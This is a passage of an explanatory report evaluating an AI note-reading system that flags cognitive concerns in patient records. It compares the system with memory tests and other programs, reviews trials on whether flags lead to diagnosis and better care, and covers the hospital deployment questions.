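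The notes are the fair standard for judging how well a language model reads, because it cannot report evidence it never received, and a prompt that made it guess would produce flags that no doctor could check. But a hospital screens patients to find those who need help, and the man with the poor memory score needs the same follow-up whether the AI overlooked his result or never had access to it. If the experts gave the AI credit for patients like him, the seven reversals are evidence that it reads well, but not that it is useful for screening.

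The FDA reserves "sensitivity" for comparisons with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether someone has the condition. For other comparisons, it recommends "positive percent agreement". Expert chart review may well be the best way to establish whether a record contains a cognitive concern, so 62% can reasonably count as sensitivity for that purpose. If the question is whether the patient has cognitive impairment, 62% would only be the AI's rate of agreement with people who had read the chart.

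### What formal testing would add

Labels based on cognitive tests would identify patients like the woman who hides her confusion. They would also show how many of the AI's flags counted as correct were for people who are actually impaired.

Tests would not settle every dispute, though. Lidia Moura told Fierce Healthcare that even a three-and-a-half-hour evaluation can leave doctors uncertain. A person who used to be exceptionally sharp can also decline noticeably and still score in the normal range, so a normal score does not make a worry baseless. A study could therefore use separate labels for concerns in the chart and impairment on testing, and report the AI's results against each. The tests would have to be done close to the dates of the notes, because a patient can decline a lot in three years.

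The team would also have to test patients the AI didn't flag. Testing all of them would be expensive, but the FDA accepts a random sample if researchers adjust the results for it. Suppose the AI flags 60 of 1,000 patients, and testing shows that 48 of them are impaired. The team also tests 188 of the 940 unflagged patients, or one in five, and finds that 20 are impaired. That implies about 100 impaired patients in the unflagged group, so the AI found 48 of roughly 148 impaired patients, or 32%. If the team didn't adjust for the sampling, it would report 48 of 68, or 71%.

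## How does it compare with memory tests and other note-reading programs?

Few patients will ever have a three-and-a-half-hour evaluation. In primary care, the usual alternative to reading notes is a short pen-and-paper test. The best known are the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA). Both are scored out of 30, and a low score suggests impairment.

### What the tests ask and how often they are right

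The MMSE takes 5 to 10 minutes, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Validated Brief Cognitive Assessment Tools* (2026). The patient gives the date and place (10 points), repeats three words and recalls them later (6), and does a task that needs attention or arithmetic (5). The last 9 points are for naming objects, repeating a phrase, following a three-step command, reading, writing and copying a drawing. A score of 23 or less out of 30 suggests impairment.

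The MoCA takes about 10 minutes and is harder. Its tasks include drawing a clock, copying a cube, repeatedly subtracting seven, saying what two things have in common and recalling five words. A score of 25 or less suggests impairment, and people with 12 years of education or less get an extra point. These times cover only giving the test, which partly explains why they are shorter than the 15 to 20 minutes Tweardy and colleagues cite.

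The most reliable figures are for the MMSE as a test for dementia. *Screening for Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (Patnode, Perdue and colleagues, 2020) pooled 15 studies of 12,796 people and found that sensitivity and specificity were both 89%. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, found a similar sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 90% for people living in the community. Based on Patnode and colleagues' figures, testing 1,000 people, 100 of whom have dementia, would detect 89 of those cases and raise 99 false alarms, so about half of the positive results would be wrong.

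The MMSE may do worse in ordinary practice. In *MMSE in primary care practice*, Tortora, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) tested 390 older people and reported an area under the curve of 0.75. This means a randomly chosen person with dementia would score lower than a randomly chosen person without it about 75% of the time, whereas the pooled figures imply at least 89%.

The MMSE's accuracy in detecting mild cognitive impairment (MCI) varies too much between studies to summarize in a single figure. Across 13 studies, Patnode and colleagues found sensitivities from 20% to 93% and specificities from 48% to 93%.

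The MoCA has no comparable pooled estimate for dementia because the seven studies in Cochrane's *Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) for the detection of dementia* differed too much to combine. In the four that used the standard cutoff, sensitivity was at least 94%, but specificity was 60% or lower. Some of the people who wrongly tested positive presumably had MCI, which the MoCA was designed to detect, so a clinic would not regard all of these results as mistakes. A lower cutoff would still make sense, because Islam and Hashem's 2023 review of 13 studies, *Accuracy of the Montreal Cognitive Assessment Tool for Detecting Mild Cognitive Impairment*, found that a cutoff of 23 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity for MCI.

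In 2025 the Alzheimer's Association published a draft guideline on which tests primary care clinicians should use to detect cognitive impairment of any severity. It suggested not using the MoCA, whose specificity ranged from 10% to 72% in five studies. It favoured the AD8, which has eight questions about recent changes that a relative can answer, and the SLUMS, a seven-minute test similar to the MoCA. The draft did not cover the MMSE, which requires a licence.

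The panel that wrote the draft also set limits on errors. In a group of 100 patients, about 34 of them impaired, it would accept up to five missed cases and ten false alarms. Tian's validation set had nearly the same prevalence, so its results can be compared with these limits. With a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 98%, the system would miss 13 of the 34 impaired patients, well over the limit, and raise about one false alarm, well under it. The panel considered missed cases worse than false alarms, and it rated the SLUMS "accurate" despite 26 false alarms per 100 patients because the test missed almost no cases.

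This comparison probably flatters Tian's system, because the panel also counted impaired people whose charts never mentioned a problem.

### Performance and documentation

A cognitive test measures what a patient can do on a particular day, while a note-reading program relies on what somebody wrote, perhaps months earlier, about a patient who may never have taken a test. The two often give different results. In Wang and colleagues' study, 14% of people had a documented concern but a normal test score.

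Those concerns may have been justified. When someone worries about their memory but tests normally, doctors call it *subjective cognitive decline*, and Wang and colleagues cite research that links it to about twice the usual risk of later dementia. For such patients, a clinical note could be more sensitive than a memory test.

But notes also reflect what doctors pay attention to. In the same study, the odds of a documented concern were about five times as high for people with Parkinson's disease as for similar people without it, and 41% lower for people with high cholesterol. High cholesterol is unlikely to protect memory. More plausibly, neurologists ask about thinking and memory, while an appointment about cholesterol leaves little time for either. Two people with equally poor memories could therefore get different results from a note-reading program because they see different doctors.

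Memory tests have biases too. The Alzheimer's Association says that age, education, literacy and cultural background all affect MMSE scores. But everyone who takes a test gets the same questions, while a program that reads notes depends on whether anyone asked the patient about cognitive problems.

### From word lists to language models

The simplest note-reading programs search for words on a list. In the 2021 study from Mass General Brigham, only 29% of the sections chosen by keyword described cognitive decline, so flagging every match would produce mostly false alarms. Lists work better when doctors use standard phrases. In Cagan and colleagues' follow-up, the experts' word list scored slightly higher than the agents' best prompt for shortness of breath.

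Researchers in the same network described an annotation tool in 2022 that sorts passages into those that suggest normal cognition, those that suggest impairment and those with no relevant information. It then ranks the notes for a clinician, who labels the patient. Massachusetts General Hospital reports that in a test on 527 patients who had had COVID-19, the tool saved an average of 1.4 minutes per patient, or about 12 hours in total. Clinicians also got faster with practice when they used the tool, but not when they read the charts by hand. Because a clinician makes every judgement, the tool has no sensitivity or specificity to compare with Tian's, but it could make the labels that Pythia needs quicker to produce.

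In *Enhancing Early Detection of Cognitive Decline in the Elderly* (2024), Du, Novoa-Laurentiev and colleagues then tested whether language models could replace programs trained specially for the task. They reused the 2021 study's notes, written in the four years before patients aged 50 or over were diagnosed with MCI. Two conventional programs, that study's neural network and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), were trained on 4,949 labelled sections, while the language models were given only a prompt. Llama 2, a predecessor of the model in Tian's system, classified 52% of 200 practice sections correctly, compared with 86.5% for GPT-4, so the team continued with GPT-4 alone.

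The final test used 1,996 randomly chosen sections, about 69 of which described cognitive decline. The error counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Method | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 6 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Neural network | 5 | 19 | 0.84 |
| XGBoost | 5 | 17 | 0.85 |
| Majority vote of all three | 4 | 7 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 came last, though it needed far fewer labels than the others. Language models have improved so much since then that these results are now mainly of historical interest, but the success of the vote is still instructive.

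By 2026, Wang and colleagues no longer needed specially trained classifiers. They split notes into passages of up to 300 words. Med42, a medical language model with 8 billion parameters, discarded passages that clearly contained no concern, and GPT-4o checked the rest. Two annotators labelled 500 passages, and a neurologist settled their disagreements. On these passages, the two models together had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a positive predictive value of 93.5%.

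The second figure is more reliable than the first. The team chose many of the 500 passages from those Med42 had marked as positive, so the sample included relatively few discarded passages, where missed concerns would be. If Med42 wrongly discarded one note in 200 across the full records, the pipeline would have missed about 3,000 notes with concerns, compared with the roughly 7,400 it flagged, and its sensitivity would be about 70%. The sample contained at most a few hundred discarded passages, too few to rule this out.

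### Predicting or diagnosing Alzheimer's disease

Other programs have a different aim. *CARE-AD* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used several language-model agents to predict, from notes written over a long period, whether patients would later develop Alzheimer's disease. For that task, a patient who later develops the disease should count as positive even if today's notes contain no cognitive concern, and a patient whose memory trouble comes from depression should count as negative, however clearly the notes describe it.

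CARE-AD, like Tian's system, reads only text. The similarly named *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) can use more evidence. A language model checks what is available for each patient, such as cognitive test results, brain scans, genetic data or protein measurements, and chooses software tools to analyse it. One tool measures shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. The model then combines the results into a report based on diagnostic guidelines.

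AD-CARE correctly diagnosed 84.9% of 10,303 cases from six groups of patients and research volunteers. Tian's system correctly classified a similar share of its validation patients, 86%, but the tasks have little in common. About half of the AD-CARE cases involved MCI or Alzheimer's disease, and the program usually had to distinguish between the two and also recognise healthy people. Its accuracy was highest, at 98.8%, in the only group with no MCI cases.

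AD-CARE also received much of the evidence that doctors use to make a diagnosis, which should make its task much easier than that of a program that has only a daughter's remark. But somebody must first test or scan the patient, so AD-CARE cannot replace a system for deciding whom to test.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It would be easy to arrange these programs in a league table, with Tian's system near the bottom.

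| Method | What each score counts | What makes a case positive | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tian's system | Patients | A concern in the chart | 62% | 98% |
| Three-way vote, Du and colleagues | Note sections | Cognitive decline in the text | 94% | over 99% |
| Med42 and GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues | Passages of up to 300 words | A concern in the text | 96% | 98.5% |
| MMSE, Patnode and colleagues | People | Dementia on clinical assessment | 89% | 89% |

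Specificity measured on single passages can't be compared directly with specificity measured on whole patients. Suppose a program has a specificity of 98.5% on single passages, and a hospital flags every patient with at least one positive passage. A healthy patient with 16 notes of three passages each gives the program 48 chances to make a mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.985⁴⁸, or about 48%, so the program would falsely flag more than half of such patients.

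Sensitivity, by contrast, rises when a patient has several notes. If a program finds 62% of the notes that contain a concern, and a patient has three such notes, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.38³, or about 95%. In practice, mistakes are not independent, partly because clinicians copy text from one note to the next, so both effects would be weaker, but still large enough to change the rankings in the table.

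The target, shown in the third column, matters just as much. If it were impairment on testing, every concern in Wang and colleagues' study would be a false alarm. If it were a later diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, some would be correct flags, but nobody could yet say which. Even among programs that look for much the same thing in notes, the definition of a positive case can differ. Du and colleagues' annotators did not count temporary problems such as memory loss caused by a medicine, so they would have labelled the man whose forgetfulness ended when he stopped his sleeping pills as negative, although his notes contain evidence of a concern.

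A fair ranking would require testing every method on the same patients, with the same labels and unit of analysis, preferably in a clinic where the answers were not known in advance. Omidi, Bacsu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, report that nobody has yet evaluated a language-model screening method in such a clinic with a preregistered plan.

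### Are five agents better than one good prompt?

A better way to judge the agents is to compare systems that differ only in whether they use agents. Lee, Wang and Yang (2025) made this comparison for heart failure, acute kidney injury and sepsis in *Automated Clinical Problem Detection from SOAP Notes using a Collaborative Multi-Agent LLM*. They chose 420 hospital notes so that the text given to the model never named the diagnosis it had to infer.

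In the simpler version, Llama 3 was called once, reasoned step by step and answered yes or no. In the other, a manager agent recruited five specialists, such as a cardiologist and a kidney doctor, all played by the same model. The specialists answered separately, then read each other's reasoning and could change their answers. This continued for up to three rounds or until four of the five agreed. If four never agreed, the manager could recruit a new team.

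The agents raised the average F1 score only slightly, from 0.493 to 0.502. Across the three conditions, they gave 900 correct answers out of 1,260, compared with 894 for the single call. They found 208 of 355 true cases instead of 202, and both versions raised 213 false alarms. Because the team allowed some randomness in the model's answers, a second run could easily produce a difference of six in either direction. The agents also needed at least five times as many calls to the model.

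Discussion among the agents sometimes made their answers worse. In one case, the agent playing a cardiologist correctly answered that a patient did not have acute kidney injury, because the level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, was falling. After reading the other agents' arguments, it switched to the majority's wrong answer. Lee and colleagues call this "groupthink" and suggest using different models for different specialists.

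Tian's agents avoid that problem because they do not discuss patients, so the relevant comparison is with a simpler way of revising a prompt. After an analysis of GPT-4's mistakes on the 200 practice sections, Du and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt describing the common ones. Accuracy on those sections rose from 86.5% to 93%. Part of that gain may have come from fitting the prompt to the practice sections, but the revised prompt also made the fewest errors of the GPT-4 prompts tried on the 1,996 new sections. Giving the model five similar, labelled sections as examples did not help, with accuracy at 85%.

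That is Pythia's basic idea, but with a single revision made by people. Pythia's results, including the selector agent's selection of round 1, do not show that more rounds or more roles would have worked better. Using five agents may save experts' time, but there is little evidence that it makes the flags more accurate.

### What a different model adds

Adding a different model has produced much larger gains than giving the same model more roles. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the passages Med42 had marked positive, the positive predictive value rose from 64.7% to 93.5%, while sensitivity fell by only about two percentage points. F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.95, nearly twenty times the gain from Lee and colleagues' debating specialists, although on a different task.

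GPT-4o is a stronger model, but part of the benefit may come from different models making different mistakes. In Du and colleagues' study, at least one of the three programs was wrong about 63 sections, but all three were wrong about only two, so a majority vote could correct most of the errors. Five copies of Llama 3.1 are much more likely than different models to fail on the same patient.

A stronger model does not guarantee better results. Omidi and colleagues describe a test in which chatbots tried to recognise Alzheimer's disease from transcripts of people describing a picture. GPT-4 averaged 38% accuracy and its predecessor 52%, largely because GPT-4 answered "unsure" for more than half of the people with the disease. In another study, researchers tried five prompt designs for GPT-4 in turn, and the final one detected MCI from conversations with a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity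 of 83%. So the prompt still matters with a stronger model, though the final design did worse on new people than on those used to develop it.

Hou and colleagues compared AD-CARE with eight language models working without its tools and guidelines. The full system improved accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Those gains are larger than the gain from having copies of a model debate each other, but AD-CARE had software that could measure a brain scan, which debate can't replace.

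A hospital can use a stronger model without sending it every note. Wang and colleagues' results imply that GPT-4o had to check only about 11,000 of the 605,177 notes, or 2%, and the team ran it in a secure cloud service that met US health privacy rules. Adding a stronger model in this way would help Tian's current system little, because a second model that checks only flagged patients can remove false alarms but cannot recover patients the first model missed. In the reconstructed validation set, there were only two false alarms to remove, and the stronger model would never receive the notes of the 16 missed patients. The hospital would first have to loosen the small model's prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with Med42, so that the small model flagged almost everyone with a possible concern.

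## Does flagging patients lead to diagnosis and better care?

An accurate flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it and the patient gets an earlier diagnosis that improves their life. Tian's team tested only accuracy. Other teams, using different programs, have studied whether flags lead to diagnoses and got conflicting results. The evidence that an earlier diagnosis helps people is even weaker.

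### The Indianapolis trial

Boustani and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether flags lead to diagnoses, a randomised trial at nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis between July 2022 and July 2024. It included 5,325 patients aged 65 or over who had no recorded diagnosis of dementia or MCI at the start. Their average age was 71, and just over half were Black.

The researchers randomly assigned whole clinics, three to each approach, partly to keep doctors' or patients' preferences from affecting which approach each patient received. One group of clinics provided usual care. Another used the Passive Digital Marker, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of dementia from the health record. The last group used both the algorithm and the Quick Dementia Rating System, ten multiple-choice questions that patients answer about themselves in less than three minutes.

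When a patient registered for a visit at one of the questionnaire clinics, the records system sent them an invitation to fill in the questionnaire through the online patient portal. If the algorithm estimated a risk above 59%, or the patient scored above 1.5 out of 30 on the questionnaire, a message went to the doctor's inbox in the records system. The message gave the main reasons for the result and recommended referral to the network's memory clinic. Uptake was poor at first, so the team retrained the staff and changed the display.

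| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patients | 1,724 | 1,300 | 2,301 |
| New diagnosis within 12 months | 12.4% | 10.3% | 15.4% |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.11) | 1.31 (1.05 to 1.64) |
| Any diagnostic assessment | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | | 0.94 (0.72 to 1.22) | 1.41 (1.12 to 1.77) |

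A diagnosis here means a new code for dementia or MCI in the record. An odds ratio of 1 means the same odds as with usual care. The ratios in the table are adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity.

The algorithm alone did not increase diagnoses, though the interval around the estimate includes both a small increase and a considerable decrease. With the questionnaire added, the diagnosis rate was three percentage points higher than with usual care, or about one extra diagnosis for every 33 patients. *Zero-cost, AI-driven digital detection identifies Alzheimer's and related dementias* (2025), a press release from the Regenstrief Institute, where Boustani works, reports a 31% increase in the rate of new diagnoses and a 41% increase in assessments, but those are increases in the odds. The rates themselves rose by about 25% and 26%, respectively.

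The team had hoped for a larger effect. The trial's protocol, *Digital detection of dementia (D3)* (Kleiman, Plewes and colleagues, 2022), predicted that the combined approach would raise diagnoses from 6% to 13%, but the usual-care clinics reached 12.4%, which left less room for improvement. The protocol also planned a twin trial at clinics in Florida, which would show whether the result holds elsewhere.

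Each group had only three clinics, and one of the nine clinics had only 27 eligible patients, so a couple of doctors with a special interest in dementia could shift a whole group's results. The team found little sign of such differences between clinics, and an analysis of clinic averages gave results in the same direction as the main one, but nine clinics are too few to rule them out.

The trial also did not check whether the diagnoses it counted were correct, so some of the extra ones may have been wrong. Some of the assessments it counted, such as thyroid tests, may have had nothing to do with memory.

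### An accurate flag that changed nothing

The algorithm partly predicted whom doctors would diagnose. Among patients at the combined clinics who had not answered the questionnaire, 24% of those with a positive result from the algorithm were diagnosed within the year, compared with 11% of those with a negative one. Boustani and colleagues found the same tendency across the trial, including at the usual-care clinics, where the algorithm ran but doctors never saw its results. However, sending doctors the results did not lead them to diagnose more people.

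Better accuracy might not have changed this. A doctor may distrust an alert or see it after the patient has gone home, and the patient may refuse the tests. None of these problems would show up in a study like Tian's.

The questionnaire seems to have made the difference, but it is unclear how. Only 476 of the 2,301 patients at the combined clinics (20.7%) completed it, perhaps because only 40% of older patients in the network had an active portal account. The trial's figures imply that 65 of those 476 patients (13.7%) received a diagnosis, compared with 290 of the 1,825 who did not complete it (15.9%). This makes it hard to attribute the difference to doctors responding to symptoms that patients reported, which would be the obvious explanation.

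The combined clinics made about 71 more diagnoses than they would have at the usual-care rate. People who answered received 65 diagnoses, so their answers would not account for the whole increase even if they led to all 65.

Boustani and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more. A doctor who had seen one patient's answers confirm an alert might take the next alert seriously, even if that patient hadn't answered the questionnaire. The trial can't separate this explanation from other possible ones. Invitations and staff training may have got people at these clinics talking about memory, or their doctors may have been more willing to diagnose dementia from the start.

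In Boustani and colleagues' trial, the diagnosis rate was 15.4% with both the algorithm and the questionnaire and 10.3% with the algorithm alone, which suggests that adding the questionnaire helps. No clinic used the questionnaire alone, so the trial can't show whether adding the algorithm to the questionnaire helps. One physician who rated the trial for an evidence service at McMaster University asked whether the algorithm added anything, since a patient's own report of symptoms might be enough to prompt a diagnosis. If so, a hospital could send out the ten-question form and do without the software. But four in five patients did not answer the questionnaire, and the algorithm doesn't need their answers.

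### How the algorithm differs from Tian's system

The Passive Digital Marker also uses clinical notes, but it combines them with diagnoses and prescriptions to predict later dementia diagnoses. Its inputs also include age, sex and race. Ben Miled, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting dementia with routine care EMR data*, trained it on records from people who later received a dementia diagnosis and people who did not, so the algorithm learned which patterns tend to come before a diagnosis. Kleiman and colleagues put its accuracy at 80% one year ahead and 77% three years ahead.

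Its output is therefore a forecast. An 80-year-old man with vascular disease could get a high score even if nobody has noticed a problem with his memory. Tian's system instead checks whether the notes contain a cognitive concern, so a correct flag is always based on something somebody wrote in them.

Doctors may find a flag that quotes the notes easier to act on than a risk score of 65%. A quotation such as "Her daughter says she keeps asking about the same bill" suggests a first question for the next visit. But the Indianapolis alerts also listed the main reasons for each result, and on their own they had no measurable effect. A trial would need to test whether quoting the notes works better.

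Two earlier trials that used memory tests instead of algorithms suggest that a program's results depend on which patients it approaches. In an Indiana trial that Boustani and colleagues describe, research assistants gave brief tests to primary care patients. Diagnosis rates in the tested and untested groups were almost the same, at 3.4% and 3.1%. A trial in the Bronx tested only patients who already had cognitive complaints, and the odds of improved dementia care were 3.4 times as high as with usual care.

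The two outcomes are not equivalent, because the Bronx team counted any new diagnosis, laboratory test, scan, prescription or referral as an improvement. Still, the Bronx patients resemble those Tian's system is meant to find, because someone had already raised a concern about them. The Bronx trial is therefore the most encouraging precedent for a note-reading system.

### Inviting high-risk patients to a visit

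Instead of alerting a busy doctor, a health system can act on a flag by inviting the patient for an assessment. In California and Washington state, researchers chose which patients to invite using a risk score called eRADAR (the electronic health record Risk of Alzheimer's and Dementia Assessment Rule). It uses vital signs, diagnoses, medicines and visits from the previous two years, but not the text of notes.

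*External Validation of the eRADAR Risk Score for Detecting Undiagnosed Dementia* reports how well the score predicted dementia diagnoses over the next 12 months. Among 129,315 older members of Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health insurer and care provider, the 10% with the highest scores included 54% of those who were later diagnosed. At the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), the figure was 44%. But the reported rates imply that only about 6% of the high scorers at Kaiser and 2% at UCSF were diagnosed within the year.

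If doctors were overlooking many of these patients, one would expect a low rate of recorded diagnoses. The eRADAR trial was designed to find such patients. Its protocol, *The electronic health record Risk of Alzheimers and Dementia Assessment Rule (eRADAR)*, makes new dementia diagnoses the main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned primary care doctors to have their high-scoring patients either invited to a "brain health" visit or given usual care. At the visit, a trained member of the research team asked about daily activities and mood, gave the MoCA, and passed the results to the patient and the doctor.

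*Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High-Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 4,688 high-risk patients across both groups. Of those invited, 29% at Kaiser and 31% at UCSF came to a visit. About half of those who came had results suggesting impairment, most often MCI. The preliminary results do not compare diagnosis rates with usual care, so they can't yet be compared with the Indianapolis figures.

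Some of the apparent impairment was probably false, because many healthy people score low on the MoCA. Low attendance is a more serious limitation. Of every 100 people invited, about 15 were found to have possible impairment and about 70 were never examined. The oldest patients were much less likely to attend than younger ones, as were Black and Asian patients compared with White patients. Doctors already record fewer dementia diagnoses than expected in Black people, so this form of outreach could widen the gap in diagnosis.

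In February 2026, before the full results were available, Kaiser began a project to build eRADAR into its records system, according to its article *Closing the gap in recognizing cognitive impairment* (Lozano, 2026). The article quotes Sascha Dublin, one of the researchers, as saying that half of the people with scores in the top 15% had dementia or MCI. But the trial found this only among those who came to a visit, fewer than a third of those invited. The people who didn't come could have been healthier or more impaired.

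People who came to a brain health visit did not always act on the result. Hsu, Greenwood-Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and Care Partner Reactions to a Primary Care Brain Health Visit*, interviewed 38 patients and 19 relatives or other companions, most of them after a result that suggested impairment. Many played down the result or blamed it on something else, and many were reluctant to see their doctor about it. Hsu and colleagues suggest booking the follow-up appointment directly, or holding the brain health visit just before a doctor's appointment.

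These losses add up. Of every 100 older people with a cognitive concern, Tian's system would flag about 62. If 30% of those 62 came to a visit, as in the eRADAR trial, the hospital would see about 19. In the earlier Indiana trial, 66% of people with a positive result refused further assessment. At that rate, about six of the original 100 would complete it. This estimate is pessimistic, because people whose families have raised the concern may well be more willing. But even if the program flagged 75 of the 100 instead of 62, only about eight would complete the assessment at the same rates.

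### What an earlier diagnosis can offer

The simplest benefit is finding a cause that a doctor can treat. The man whose forgetfulness came from sleeping pills needed only to stop taking them. An assessment that found the cause sooner would have spared him months of confusion. An accurate flag helps such a patient even though he has no brain disease.

A diagnosis gives people with cognitive impairment time to arrange their money, living situation and future care while they can still decide for themselves. Lozano adds that undiagnosed people are more exposed to financial scams and accidents, and that other illnesses get worse when someone can't manage their medicines. *Improving Early Detection of Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults in Primary Care*, which gives a geriatrics summit's recommendations, argues that organised care can help at every stage of dementia.

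These benefits are plausible, but trials have found little evidence of them. The fullest review is *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (USPSTF, 2020), by the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of volunteer experts whose recommendations determine which preventive care Americans get at no cost. The panel found only one trial that compared screening with no screening and then tracked how participants fared, the same Indiana trial of 4,005 people. After a year, the two groups did not differ in quality of life, use of health care or planning for future care. But most people with a positive result refused follow-up, and 42% of the quality-of-life data were missing at 12 months, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

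Support for carers has somewhat better evidence. Across nine trials, training and information for carers reduced their burden by an average of 2.5 points on an 88-point scale. Across 20 trials, it reduced symptoms of depression by 2.7 points on a 60-point scale. Programmes in which help is coordinated by a care manager reduced burden by about 4 points. But most of these trials involved people with moderate dementia. A note-reading system is meant to find people well before that stage, when their relatives may have less burden to relieve.

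The USPSTF found that older Alzheimer's drugs, such as donepezil and memantine, improved scores by 1 to 2.5 points on a 70-point cognitive scale, less than doctors generally regard as important. Four trials in people with MCI found no improvement in cognition. Donepezil and related drugs often cause side effects, and some trials reported more fainting, falls and slow heart rates.

### Anti-amyloid drugs

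Two newer drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, are the strongest reason to diagnose Alzheimer's disease early. These antibodies clear beta-amyloid from the brain. Doctors can prescribe them only for MCI or mild dementia, and only after a scan or other test has confirmed amyloid, so a patient diagnosed two years late may no longer qualify.

Lecanemab and donanemab slow decline, but only slightly. In lecanemab's main trial, published in 2023 with 1,795 participants, people on the drug worsened by 1.21 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 points for those on placebo. The difference was 0.45 points, or 27% less decline. Donanemab's main trial, also from 2023, found a difference of about 0.7 points on the same scale. Neither drug restores lost memory, and doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice effects of this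 size.

The main danger of lecanemab and donanemab is swelling or bleeding in the brain. Scans showed swelling in about 13% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo. Most cases caused no symptoms, but a few were severe, and the donanemab researchers linked three deaths to the drug. People who carry two copies of a gene variant called APOE ε4 have the highest risk. Patients also need regular infusions and repeated brain scans.

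Only some of the patients a note-reading program flags could take either drug. The rest would include people with depression, dementia from another cause, disease that is already too advanced, or too high a risk of bleeding. The drugs strengthen the case for looking early, but a hospital can't justify a flagging system by the drugs alone unless it knows how many of its flagged patients end up eligible.

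### Distress, labels and false alarms

The trials have found limited distress, although an unexpected letter about memory could frighten people. In the Indiana trial, people offered screening were no more depressed or anxious at one, six or twelve months than those not offered it. *Patient acceptability of brain health screening in primary care* (Greenwood-Hickman, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 426 people who had attended eRADAR visits. More than 90% found the visit helpful for understanding their brain health, and about 11% said it had upset them. Some worried about their results, while others thought poor hearing had spoiled the test or found the questions patronising.

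The survey probably makes the visits look a little better than they were. Between a third and a half of visitors did not respond. Only 13% of respondents had been told to see their doctor about memory, although about half of all visitors had results suggesting impairment. People who received bad news may have been less likely to respond.

A diagnosis can be harder on patients than the test itself. The US Preventive Services Task Force found that studies conflict on whether people who know they have cognitive impairment suffer more stress and depression. It also plans to look for practical consequences of a diagnosis for insurance, driving and independence.

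MCI makes this harder because its course varies widely. About a third of people with MCI develop dementia within five years, but studies have found that 10% to 40% return to normal over four to five years. Someone in the second group might give up driving or sell a house to prepare for a decline that never comes. A program that finds more people with MCI will find more from both groups, and a doctor often can't tell them apart on the first visit.

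Some people never take in their diagnosis. *Dementia diagnosis underreporting is common and associated with reduced care engagement* (Minhas, 2026) summarises a study in which people who did not report their recorded diagnosis were less engaged in their care and did less planning. More severe illness could explain both the failure to report and the lower engagement and planning, so the study doesn't prove that a clearer conversation would help. But it is a reason not to treat a new diagnosis code in the record, the outcome counted in the Indianapolis trial, as proof that a patient has benefited.

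### The Task Force's position

In 2020, as in 2014, the USPSTF concluded that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits of screening older adults for cognitive impairment against the harms. The panel stressed that it was recommending neither for nor against screening. It also noted that none of the treatments it reviewed had been tested specifically in people found through screening.

The panel is updating its review. The draft research plan, also titled *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (USPSTF, 2025), adds lecanemab and donanemab to the treatments under review and includes the question of whether a diagnosis helps patients, families and doctors make decisions. The panel posted the *Final Research Plan* (USPSTF, 2025) on 12 June 2025.

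A new recommendation may take a long time. Scientific American reported in mid-2026 that the panel had not met since March 2025. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired its two leaders in May 2026. Nobody had replaced five members whose terms ended in December, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US Health Secretary Kennedy fires heads of key preventive health panel*. The health department postponed a July meeting until August so that it could appoint new members.

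Even a finished update might not answer the question for note-reading programs. The draft plan covers short tests given to the patient and leaves out questionnaires based on patients' or relatives' own reports. Under that definition, Tian's system, eRADAR and the Indianapolis questionnaire would not count as screening instruments.

### Is following up a recorded concern screening?

The 2020 conclusion applies only to people without recognised signs or symptoms. When a patient, relative or clinician has noticed signs, even subtle ones, the USPSTF does not consider a doctor's assessment of them to be screening, and it urges doctors to stay alert to such signs. If a daughter says that her mother keeps asking about the same bill, testing the mother's memory is ordinary care, even if the doctor forgets the remark and a program finds it three months later.

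A flag based on hints that nobody recognised as signs is harder to classify. The doctor who wrote the invented note recorded a missed appointment and a half-full pill box because they might explain high blood pressure. A program that connects them is detecting something new, which is much closer to screening. A score such as eRADAR, which can be high because of age and past illness alone, is clearly screening.

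Memory complaints are also common. The USPSTF cites studies in which 50% to 75% of adults had at least minor concerns about their memory. If a program flagged every such remark, following up recorded concerns would mean testing most older patients, which would be little different from screening everyone.

The strict prompt in Tian's system flags mainly patients whose notes directly describe a problem, so most of its flags would probably fall outside the Task Force's definition of screening. A looser prompt would find more of the patients the strict one misses. But it would rely on weaker evidence in people nobody has yet worried about, for whom the benefit of looking for cognitive decline is least certain.

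## What must a hospital settle before using it?

Each hospital must choose between a strict prompt and a looser one, because Tian's team did not release a program ready for patients. "This is not a finished product," Hossein Estiri told TechTarget, adding that he wanted others to validate and improve it. In April 2026 the New England Council reported that Mass General Brigham was seeking philanthropic money to launch a pilot within three to four months. By early December there seemed to be no public sign that it had begun. A hospital that wants to go ahead now therefore can't draw on anyone else's experience of using the AI with real patients.

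### How many charts to label

A hospital first needs to know what share of its own patients with a cognitive concern the system would miss. To measure this, clinicians who haven't seen the system's answers have to label a random sample of the patients the hospital plans to screen. The sample can't include any patient whose notes were used to revise the prompt.

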